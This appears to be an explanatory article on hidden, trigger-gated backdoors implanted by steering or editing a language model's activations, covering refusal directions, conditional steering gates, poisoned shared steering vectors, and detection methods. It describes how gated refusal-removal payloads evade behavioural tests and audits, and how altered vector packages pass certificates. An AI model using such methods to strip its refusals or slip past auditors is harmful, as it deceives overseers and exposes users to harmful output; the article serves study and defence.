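# Hidden, trigger-dependent behaviour implanted by steering or editing a language model's activations, and how it can be detected

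## How a change to a model's activations can act as a backdoor

A large language model writes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, and using the last of them to choose the next word. Someone who changes those numbers while the model runs can change what it writes without retraining it. Researchers call this activation steering and mostly do it openly, for instance to reduce bias or to stop a model from giving overconfident answers. An attacker can also use it, by making the change take effect only when a certain word or kind of context appears in the input. The model then passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when the attacker's condition is met. Security researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor. Whether anyone can find it depends a good deal on where the change is made.

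### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a smallish open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

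x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total for each token is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation there. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that an outsider adds at one layer reaches all later layers just as a block's output would, and the architecture doesn't record where it came from.

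The MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, the fixed numbers that training sets. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each block as a store of key-value pairs:

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key, and the product x·Kᵀ gives a score for how well the incoming vector matches each key. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each remaining score multiplies its key's value (a row of V), and the block adds the sum of these products to the residual stream. To check whether keys correspond to recognisable patterns, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key matched military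 passages ending in "base" or "bases", and another, in the top layer, matched passages about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of the example that most strongly activated its key only about 3.5% of the time, although this is far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, so the key-value description is only approximate. It matters for backdoors because a key detects a pattern and its value is what the block adds to its output when that pattern appears. An attacker who can rewrite both can make a chosen pattern trigger a chosen output.

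### Steering vectors

Steering needs a vector that stands for a behaviour. An early method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took two prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate, and subtracted one activation from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, which averages out much of the noise. Their pairs consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. In general form, the steering vector v is a difference of means:

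v = (mean activation over prompts that show the behaviour) − (mean activation over prompts that do not)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, at least roughly, and the behaviour is what remains. While the model runs, the steering program replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where the number α sets the strength and its sign sets the direction. No weight changes.

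How well steering works depends on the behaviour. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts being changed by its developers), Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of the corrigible answer in Llama 2 13B from 0.57 to 0.83 by adding the vector, and lowered it to 0.45 by subtracting it. In the same table, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Large values of α also degrade the text.

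### The refusal direction

Refusal is the behaviour that matters most for backdoors because it keeps a model from giving users harmful output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and chose one vector for each model. When they added this vector to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. When they removed the component along the vector's direction from every activation, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

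Arditi and colleagues also showed that exactly the same erasure can be achieved by editing the weights, so that no matrix that writes to the residual stream writes along the refusal direction. The edited model runs without any special code. They measured its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, on 159 harmful requests. The rate was 79% for Qwen 7B. For Llama 2 7B, it was 23% with the model's standard system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and 80% without it, so refusal depends on more than this direction.

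Later work further complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions that each affect refusal with little effect on one another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering unsafe requests, vague requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions differed substantially, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

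An attacker therefore needs only one good direction, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the original method to attack Qwen3-8B. The auditor's task is harder, because comparing a suspicious vector with one known refusal direction could easily miss a different vector that has the same effect.

### What makes it a backdoor

A backdoor pairs a payload, the hidden behaviour, with a trigger, the word, phrase or kind of context that switches it on. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) give the attacker two goals: effectiveness, meaning that the payload appears when the trigger is present, and stealthiness, meaning that the model otherwise behaves like the clean one. If the payload disables refusal, a stealthy backdoor must leave the model both helpful on harmless requests and able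 to refuse harmful ones when the trigger is absent, because a safety test will include harmful requests.

The trigger can be a natural feature of the input rather than an inserted string. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice set off the payload. In Whisper-medium, the payload appeared on 90.2% of new recordings of that person and on 1.7% of recordings of other people. How stealthy the backdoor appeared depended on the test. On one standard test of clean speech, the altered model's word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%, but on another it roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%.

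The definition of a backdoor is hard to apply in practice. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a multi-year programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They point out that a model which consistently gets one kind of input wrong may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and the two can look alike from the outside. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their training data that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. Detectors in the programme raised many false alarms for such reasons.

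Plain steering achieves effectiveness and fails at stealthiness. The update h′ = h + αv applies to every input, so the changed behaviour is there for anyone who looks. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give a simple case: with a refusal vector added, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. Steering towards compliance has the mirror-image problem, since the first routine safety test would find the model answering requests it ought to refuse. What turns steering into a backdoor is a gate, a test that decides whether the intervention applies to a given input:

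h′ = h + g(x)·αv

Here g(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues openly built a similar gate to choose what a model refuses, so a gate alone is not a sign of bad intent.

When g(x) is 0, h′ equals h exactly, so every later layer and the output are the same as in the clean model. If the gate never opens without the trigger, a tester can run any number of benchmarks that lack the trigger and see no difference. In practice, gates do sometimes open without it, and one built from weights may not close completely, so there may be small differences to measure. But an auditor can't rely on behaviour alone and has to inspect the component that contains the gate.

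### Four places where the intervention can live

Steering in its basic form is a small addition to the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Making this addition requires the access of whoever operates the model, so the attacker could be the hosting company, an insider, or an intruder with similar rights. The checkpoint (the saved file of weights) stays identical to the official release, so comparing the two files won't reveal the change. An auditor has to inspect the running software, including every library that can change activations between layers. Customers who use the model over the internet can't inspect the checkpoint or the software.

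Even an honest operator may have no record of what an add-on did to a model's activations. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and distribution formats and found that add-ons could read and write the residual stream at any layer without any log of what they did.

People share steering vectors, and the prompt sets for making them, much as they share other software. An attacker can publish a malicious file and wait for a victim to download it, without needing access to the victim's machine. Yan and colleagues found no digital signatures or hash checks (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents) in the distribution of these add-ons. Such checks would show that a file had not changed since its author published it, but not that the author was honest. An auditor has to examine both the vector and the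 prompts behind it, because Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that small changes to the prompts can produce a vector that makes the model less likely to refuse requests. The auditor also has to check whether the file runs code when loaded, which many of these add-ons' formats allow, because that code could apply the vector only when a trigger appears.

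**The model's code.** Public repositories distribute a model's weights together with its architecture, the code that defines its layers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied an attacker who tampers with that code before release, as the provider or as someone further along the supply chain, and afterwards has no access to the user's data, prompts or servers. Their attack puts the gate in the code and stores the steering vector among the weights as an ordinary-looking parameter. Scanning the weights alone would therefore miss the gate, which is what makes the steering a backdoor. They conclude that auditors must inspect the executable code that comes with a model.

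If a backdoor is in the weights, the model's ordinary computation determines when the hidden behaviour switches on, and the backdoor is present in any program that runs the checkpoint. The attacker needs write access to the weights at some point before deployment. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) name two kinds of people with this access: third parties who upload modified checkpoints to public hubs, and insiders at the company that develops the model. Model editing, which changes selected weights directly by calculation, takes far less computing than training. Ordinary training can also implant a backdoor in the weights, as with sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears.

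The most useful thing an auditor can have is a reference model, a version assumed to be clean. Zeng and colleagues advise comparing a checkpoint with its declared base, because fine-tuning shifts weights broadly, whereas their attack makes large changes to a few weight vectors. This comparison suits backdoors made by local edits, but it helps less with backdoors made by training and doesn't help at all if the declared base is compromised.

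An attacker can sometimes implant the same behaviour in more than one of these places, and each version leaves quite different evidence. Arditi and colleagues' method for removing refusal works equally well as a run-time change or a weight edit, and Yin and colleagues designed their method to convert steering into weight edits.

### Three questions a detector can answer

"Can this backdoor be detected?" runs together at least three problems, and a tool that solves one may be useless for the others.

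Before deployment, an auditor can check whether a model has been altered without knowing the trigger, and sometimes without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets, but was considerably weaker on large ones. Every fine-tuned model differs from its base, and detecting a difference does not by itself show what the change does.

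Another question is whether the current input is triggering hidden behaviour. Answering it requires monitoring the model's activations while it is in use. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents almost perfectly under controlled conditions. A probe can raise an alarm without identifying the trigger, but it can't detect the behaviour until the trigger appears, so months of normal use without an alarm are weak evidence that the model is safe.

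The third problem is finding the trigger itself, which is called trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues say this was arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computation. They considered the problem unsolved for large language models because there are so many possible texts and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the general direction of a conversation. Researchers have made progress on simpler triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged most of the poisoned models in its tests, which included models with up to 14 billion parameters.

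A search can also identify the general topic of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a sleeper agent triggered by a specific deployment-related marker. The method ranked a cluster of deployment-related phrases first among its candidate triggers. An auditor could have used them to narrow the search, but none of them set off the payload.

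## Conditional activation steering as an openly declared tool

Lee and colleagues built their gate because a refusal vector on its own makes a model refuse nearly everything. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), presented at ICLR 2025, lets an operator enforce rules such as refusing any request that involves hate speech. The operator writes the rule and can publish it. CAST otherwise has all the working parts of a backdoor, so it shows how such a gate works and how often it fails.

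### Two vectors and a threshold

CAST needs two vectors, each as long as the model's activations. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, usually for refusal. The condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones. While the model processes the prompt, the program takes the activation h at a chosen layer, measures how well it lines up with c, and adds v if the score passes a threshold θ:

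h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·αv

f(s) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The formula uses a single h for brevity, but in practice the check comes at an earlier layer than the addition.

The similarity term is simpler than it looks. The projection is proj_c h = (c·h/|c|²)c, and its length is |c·h|/|c|. Its dot product with h is (c·h)²/|c|². Putting these into the definition of cosine similarity gives

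sim(h, proj_c h) = [(c·h)²/|c|²] / [|h|·|c·h|/|c|] = |c·h| / (|c||h|) = |cos(c, h)|

So the gate tests the absolute cosine of the angle between h and c.

Suppose c = (1, 0, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The activation h = (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and its projection onto c is (3, 0, 0), so it scores 3/5 = 0.6 and the program steers it. The activation h = (1, 4, 0) has length √17, about 4.12, so it scores about 0.24 and the program doesn't steer it. Doubling an activation doesn't change its score, which depends only on direction. Reversing its component along c doesn't change the score either, so (−3, 4, 0) also scores 0.6, although it points away from c. Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through tanh, which compresses every entry into the range from −1 to 1, because this made the gate more predictable. The score then only approximates the absolute cosine.

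Steering can also be applied when the score falls below θ, as it was for harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro, one of the models in the study. An auditor who finds a condition vector therefore can't assume that the prompts most aligned with it trigger steering. The threshold also means little by itself, because a value that suits one model can be several times too high for another.

CAST checks the condition only once, during the pass in which the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the program adds v in every later pass, so the steering affects every token of the reply. A wrong decision therefore affects the whole reply. Someone who started monitoring halfway through would see a steady push towards refusal but no sign of what triggered it.

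### Fitting the gate and testing it

To make the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For the condition vector, they used a language model to write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. For both vectors, they took the first principal component of the centred activations, the direction along which the examples vary most, instead of a difference of means. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

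They tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from the benchmark Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, plain steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, plain steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
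| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Plain steering made six of the seven models refuse at least 80% of harmless prompts. With the gate, no model refused more than 6.8% of them. But CAST also lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with plain steering, in every model except the largest. Danube refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so some of its remaining failures come from the steering itself rather than the gate.

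These figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench questions and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, so the test prompts closely resembled the data used to build the gate. The scoring also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed word such as "illegal" or "harmful", and a compliant answer with a warning might well contain one. This may partly explain why NeuralDaredevil, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusal behaviour, still scored 25.8% before steering.

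### Rules that combine conditions

An operator can give CAST several condition vectors, each with its own layer and threshold. A rule that refuses both adult content and social stereotypes simply opens the gate if either score passes its threshold:

f = 1 if sim_adult > θ_adult or sim_stereotype > θ_stereotype, and 0 otherwise

To test finer rules, Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,300 ordinary prompts into five versions each, covering sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They could add refusal for one category or for several at once. They could also reverse the comparison to make a model refuse everything except one category, which would suit an assistant meant to answer only health questions. The reversed rule also worked on four kinds of request left out of the fitting, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better for hate speech than for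 legal opinions, apparently because hate speech is further in meaning from the other categories.

Rules can also remove refusal. Subtracting the behaviour vector instead of adding it made a model answer chosen categories of request that it had previously refused. When the researchers combined rules that added refusal with rules that removed it, the two sometimes interfered, making the added refusals less reliable.

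### Where the gate opens by mistake

Other teams have since fitted CAST to their own models and tested it on less familiar prompts, with worse results. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *AlphaSteer* that three models with CAST scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. Without CAST, one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, had solved 96% of the problems in the easier set. They attribute the zero scores to the gate opening on mathematics as if it were malicious, which made the models refuse to answer. Scores on a standard check for excessive refusal, which uses safe questions that look dangerous, fell by only 2 to 6 points, so that check would hardly have revealed the problem.

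Conversely, steering can damage one area while leaving general ability intact. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started with 50 harmful prompts per model that the model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, half with the same sentence structure and half with the same alarming words. CAST raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 31.2% to 81.5%. But the share of harmless neighbours that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, losing 22 points on the neighbours and about half a point on MMLU.

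Each of these studies used a new gate with its own vectors and threshold, so together they don't give a single error rate for CAST. The errors do seem to have a common cause. Cosine similarity measures direction, so a prompt can line up with the condition vector while having little in common with any of the examples used to build it. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* and add what they call a support gate. It estimates how close a prompt's activation is to the examples used to build the steering, compares that with the values for a reference set of familiar prompts, and weakens or withholds the steering when the prompt is too unusual. This check ought to catch inputs like mathematics problems, which resemble neither hate speech nor everyday instructions.

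### From thresholds to probes

A hard threshold gives a yes or no for the whole reply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), replaced it with a probe at each layer that gives every token a score between 0 and 1:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The program then blends the original activation with the steered one in proportion to the score. When the steering consists of adding a vector, the blend works out as

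h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·(h + αv) = h + g(h)·αv

This is CAST's gating formula with a continuous value instead of an on/off switch, and the strength can vary within a single reply. The probes need very little data. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained them on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences.

The comparison used settings that reduced the model's general ability by about the same small amount. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST reduced the toxicity rate only from 18.5% to 14.1%, because its gate was so strict that it seldom applied the steering, and stronger steering couldn't make up for that. Plain steering reduced the rate to 4.5%, and adding DSAS to the same steering reduced it to 3.5%, so plain steering accounted for most of DSAS's improvement over CAST in that model. The gate mattered more in Qwen 2.5 7B, where toxicity fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with plain steering, 11.1% with CAST and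 9.8% with DSAS.

The probes still make many mistakes. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, they classified 76% to 80% correctly, with an AUROC of 84% to 88%. In the same study, the search for CAST's threshold reached an F1 score of 70% to 73% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). A sliding gate changes the effect of a mistake. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added so much noise to the training data that the probes learned nothing useful, the scores settled around 0.5 and the program steered everything at about half strength. They regard this as a safe way to fail, but it would not suit anyone trying to hide a behaviour, which would then appear in ordinary replies. Even a well-trained probe of this kind never gives exactly zero, so it changes every activation slightly, whereas a closed hard gate changes none.

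Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, went further and gated each entry of the activation separately:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m ⊙ v)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and g can be the gate from either CAST or DSAS. An entry of m is 1 only when two conditions hold. First, the activation's value at that position must reliably differ between examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour, which the researchers establish in advance. Second, its current value must be more probable under the unwanted examples than under the wanted ones, which the program calculates at every step by treating both sets as normal distributions. In Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding these gates reduced them to 0.48%, within the same limits on lost ability. In Qwen 3 1.7B the gain was smaller, from 4.06% to 2.32%. Most of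 the gain came from checking the current values rather than from selecting entries in advance.

That test assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally common, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. The imbalance can be large in real use. If 1% of text were toxic, an entry's value would have to be more than 99 times as probable under the toxic examples for toxicity to be the more likely explanation, but their gate opens as soon as the ratio passes 1. The added vector also varies from token to token, so an auditor would learn less by comparing it with a known steering vector.

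Sheng and colleagues steer without a separate gate. They add λΔh to the activation h, where λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix fitted so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept its mathematics scores under this steering. Because one matrix contains both the condition and the behaviour, an auditor would find no threshold or condition vector to examine.

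Better results after adding a gate don't prove that the gate is choosing well. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering that shortens a model's reasoning, included a control that the other studies could use. Its gate was a probe meant to suspend steering where the model's doubts were productive, and it skipped 27.8% of the points where steering could apply. The control skipped 28.2% of them at random. Random skipping gave slightly higher accuracy (87.75% against 86.75%) and saved more tokens (29.5% against 20.1%). The probe preserved twice as many productive episodes of doubt, but it also let through long runs of redundant doubt.

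### What separates a declared condition from a hidden one

CAST and a gated backdoor use the same formula, and Lee and colleagues describe the condition vector as acting like a trigger. Their experiments on removing refusal resemble a backdoor even more closely, because switching off refusal for certain prompts is exactly the payload an attacker would want.

Sheng and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the refusal vector in their method to support jailbreaks or backdoors. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mention censorship and jailbreaking as possible misuses, but argue that DSAS adds no new ability to produce harmful content, since it only governs when existing steering applies. That is true of the content, but a backdoor also needs this control over when steering applies, which plain steering lacks.

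Disclosure gives an auditor a claim to check. If an operator states that a model refuses legal questions and nothing else, a tester can send it legal questions, questions close to law, and unrelated ones, and compare the refusal rates with those of the unsteered model. The statement could still be false or incomplete, and the mathematics failures show that even an honest operator may not know everything that triggers the steering. Intent matters for judging the operator, but it has little effect on how easily testers can detect the behaviour. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing that a company is secretly suppressing discussion of a political topic, because the condition is broad. One rare phrase is a much narrower condition, but if the company blocks it openly, nobody needs to discover it.

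How hard an undisclosed condition is to find by testing depends mainly on how often the tester happens to meet it. Suppose that a share p of the test prompts open the gate. With n independent prompts, the chance of opening it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger is a broad topic that appears in 5% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 99.4% chance of including it at least once. If it is a secret phrase that appears in one prompt in a million, 10,000 prompts give only a 1% chance, and a 95% chance takes about three million. The tester would still have to notice one strange reply among millions of normal ones.

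Broad conditions are also easier to detect because testers can list topics. Sorry-Bench covers 45 categories of harm with 450 prompts, and on those prompts CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro from 19.3% to 83.3%, a change testers would easily notice. They couldn't list every possible phrase, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten tokens. A gate built for a topic can also open by mistake on related topics, producing clues like the harmless questions that Canesse and colleagues saw Llama refuse. A tester who finds a few odd refusals can ask more questions of the same kind. A gate built for a rare phrase may not produce such clues, although a badly fitted one could still open on similar wording. All the CAST experiments used broad topics, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a gate built for a single phrase would perform.

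A broad set of tests helps only if it covers the topic that triggers the steering. The p in the formula is the share of the tester's prompts that trigger it, which may be very different from the share in ordinary use. MMLU scores barely changed even when a gate was making the model refuse more than a quarter of certain harmless questions.

An auditor who has the condition vector, the threshold and the direction of comparison can score a large collection of texts and read the ones that trigger the steering or come closest to triggering it. The auditor doesn't have to recognise the implanted behaviour in the model's replies. The software that Lee and colleagues released already lets operators review these scores to help them choose thresholds.

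## Steering vectors supplied by someone else

Lee and colleagues made their own vectors and knew what had gone into them, but other users download vectors that someone else made. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for models such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe the sharing of vectors as still small compared with the sharing of whole models.

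### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu (2023), in *Backdoor Activation Attack*, argued early on that steering vectors could be used to attack a model. Their method, the Trojan Activation Attack, needs a safety-trained chat model and a "teacher", usually a related model without the safety training. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two models' replies to get a vector that could push the chat model towards the teacher's behaviour. They added this vector at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B while the models ran.

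The effects were large but uneven. On prompts about minority groups, the share of toxic replies rose from 3% to 83% in Llama 2 and from 35% to 94% in Vicuna. Vicuna's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 82% to 2%, while Llama 2's fell only from 76% to 48%. The share of Llama 2's answers that were both true and informative dropped by about ten percentage points. Some of the harmful output was of little use; for example, a steered model complied with a request for code to write spam emails but did the task poorly.

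Despite the paper's title, the attack has no input trigger. Wang and Shu say it works regardless of the prompt, so it is plain steering, and a routine toxicity test would expose it. In their scenario, the attacker releases the altered model through an online service or a model-sharing site. They suggest checking that a deployed model comes with no extra files, but that wouldn't help someone who has installed a steering file on purpose. They also suggest, but did not test, designing models so that adding a vector produces nonsense.

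*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later included the attack in a benchmark of eight backdoor methods, the only one it classes as a hidden state attack. The other seven methods have triggers in the input, such as a rare word or a topic. For this one, the benchmark lists the activation vector as the trigger, so the attack's scores "with trigger" and "without trigger" compare a steered model with an unsteered one. These scores can't show whether a model would behave well until some condition was met.

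The scores were erratic even as a measure of steering. The vector raised the success rate on harmful requests from 19% to 70% in Vicuna, but in Llama 2 13B the rate fell from 28% to 25%. When Llama 2 13B only had to choose between two prepared answers, the rate rose from 25% to 98%. No single steering strength suited every model and task, and searching for a good one took a lot of computation. The benchmark rates the practicality of hidden state attacks as low, the worst rating among its four classes of attack. It also includes seven defences, but the researchers tested them only on backdoors made by poisoning training data, so the results don't show whether any of them would catch an added vector.

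### A formatting aid that weakens refusal

In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study, the attacker publishes a package that looks useful. It contains pairs of texts, the steering vector computed from them, a recommended strength, and a certificate that lets the user confirm that the vector comes from those texts. A careful user might recompute the vector, read the texts, and try the vector on ordinary prompts. Most of the malicious packages in the study would have passed all three checks.

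Each package had 20 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair made the same request, but one also contained an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase for a lowercase vector. The attack left the instruction unchanged and replaced about 6% of the remaining tokens, mostly with near-synonyms such as "concise" for "short". It chose replacements whose small effects on the average together pushed against refusal.

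The clean vectors were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines between −0.10 and 0.10. The altered vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with the opposite of the refusal direction. A vector can tilt this far and still have its advertised effect because most of it remains at right angles to the refusal direction. For a cosine of c, the length of that part is √(1 − c²) times the vector's full length, or about 81% when c is 0.59.

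The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for four features (Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text). They ran the attack three times for each of the eight model-feature pairs and tried every vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A majority vote of three language models determined whether each reply to a harmful prompt was itself harmful, and the vote was unanimous for 96% of replies.

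The models complied with 20% to 55% of the harmful requests with the altered vectors. Compliance stayed below 11% in seven of the eight pairs with clean vectors at the same strength. The effect was largest in Llama with the lowercase vector, where compliance rose from 4% to 55%, although the three runs varied considerably.

The alteration hardly weakened the advertised effect. In six of the eight pairs, the altered and clean vectors produced the promised feature at rates within seven percentage points of each other. In the other two, the altered vector produced it more often, by 8 and 11 points, so a user comparing the two on ordinary prompts might well have preferred the malicious version. Gemma's lowercase vector worked poorly even in its clean version, which produced lowercase replies only 14% of the time and let through 25% of harmful requests, so a careful user would probably have discarded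 it.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

The program adds the same vector to every prompt, without a gate. The vector weakens the model's tendency to refuse, which makes no visible difference on a harmless request the model would have answered anyway, but lets it answer a harmful request it would otherwise have refused. Harmful requests therefore act as a trigger because of the model's own behaviour, although nobody has written a test to recognise them. The activations change on every input, but a user who has just installed a steering vector expects that.

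This trigger is broad, so a tester who thinks to check for it will find it quickly. If a vector makes the model comply with 20% of harmful requests, 20 independent requests have about a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Because the model also complies with some harmful requests under clean vectors, the tester should compare the rate with that of the unsteered model. Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend testing shared vectors on adversarial prompts for this reason. But someone who downloads a vector for Spanish output has no obvious reason to run a safety test on it.

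The certificate proves that the published vector equals the difference of means over the published texts, which rules out a vector swapped in afterwards. It doesn't help here because the attacker altered the texts themselves, and the altered vector is the correct result for those texts.

Reading the texts works a little better. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that looked harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts used as a control and none of the 448 harmless or unaltered texts, but only 17 of the 960 altered ones. Eleven of those 17 were versions of a single text, in which the substitutions had accidentally produced phrases that suggested a danger to children.

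The audit could be somewhat more effective than its rate per text implies. It raised no false alarms on the clean texts, so one flag would justify rejecting a whole package. The 960 texts made up 24 packages, so the 17 flags could have exposed at most 17 packages, and at least seven would have passed. An attacker could also run the same audit before publishing.

### Removing the refusal direction

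A user who doesn't trust a vector can remove the part of it that acts on refusal. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·r measures how far the vector v extends along r, and the defence subtracts that much of r:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

Because r·r = 1, nothing remains along r:

v′·r = v·r − (v·r)(r·r) = 0

If r = (1, 0) and v = (−5, 12), their dot product is −5 and the length of v is 13. The cosine is therefore about −0.38, so v weakens refusal about as much as a typical altered vector does. Subtracting −5 times r gives v′ = (0, 12), which keeps 92% of the original length. The vector (5, 12), which strengthens refusal, also becomes (0, 12), because the formula removes any effect along r.

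Applied to the altered vectors, this lowered the success rate on harmful requests by 27 points on average. Aidakhmetov and colleagues express the result as the share of the gap between altered and clean vectors that the defence closed:

share recovered = (altered − defended) / (altered − clean)

On average, the defence recovered 82% of the gap between the altered and clean vectors' success rates. If an altered vector had a success rate of 50% and the clean one 5%, that would leave about 13%. In three of the eight pairs, the rate fell to or below the clean level. The advertised feature appeared about as often as before, with changes of at most nine points. The defence also made little difference to clean vectors that worked properly, so a user could apply it to every download without first deciding which look suspicious.

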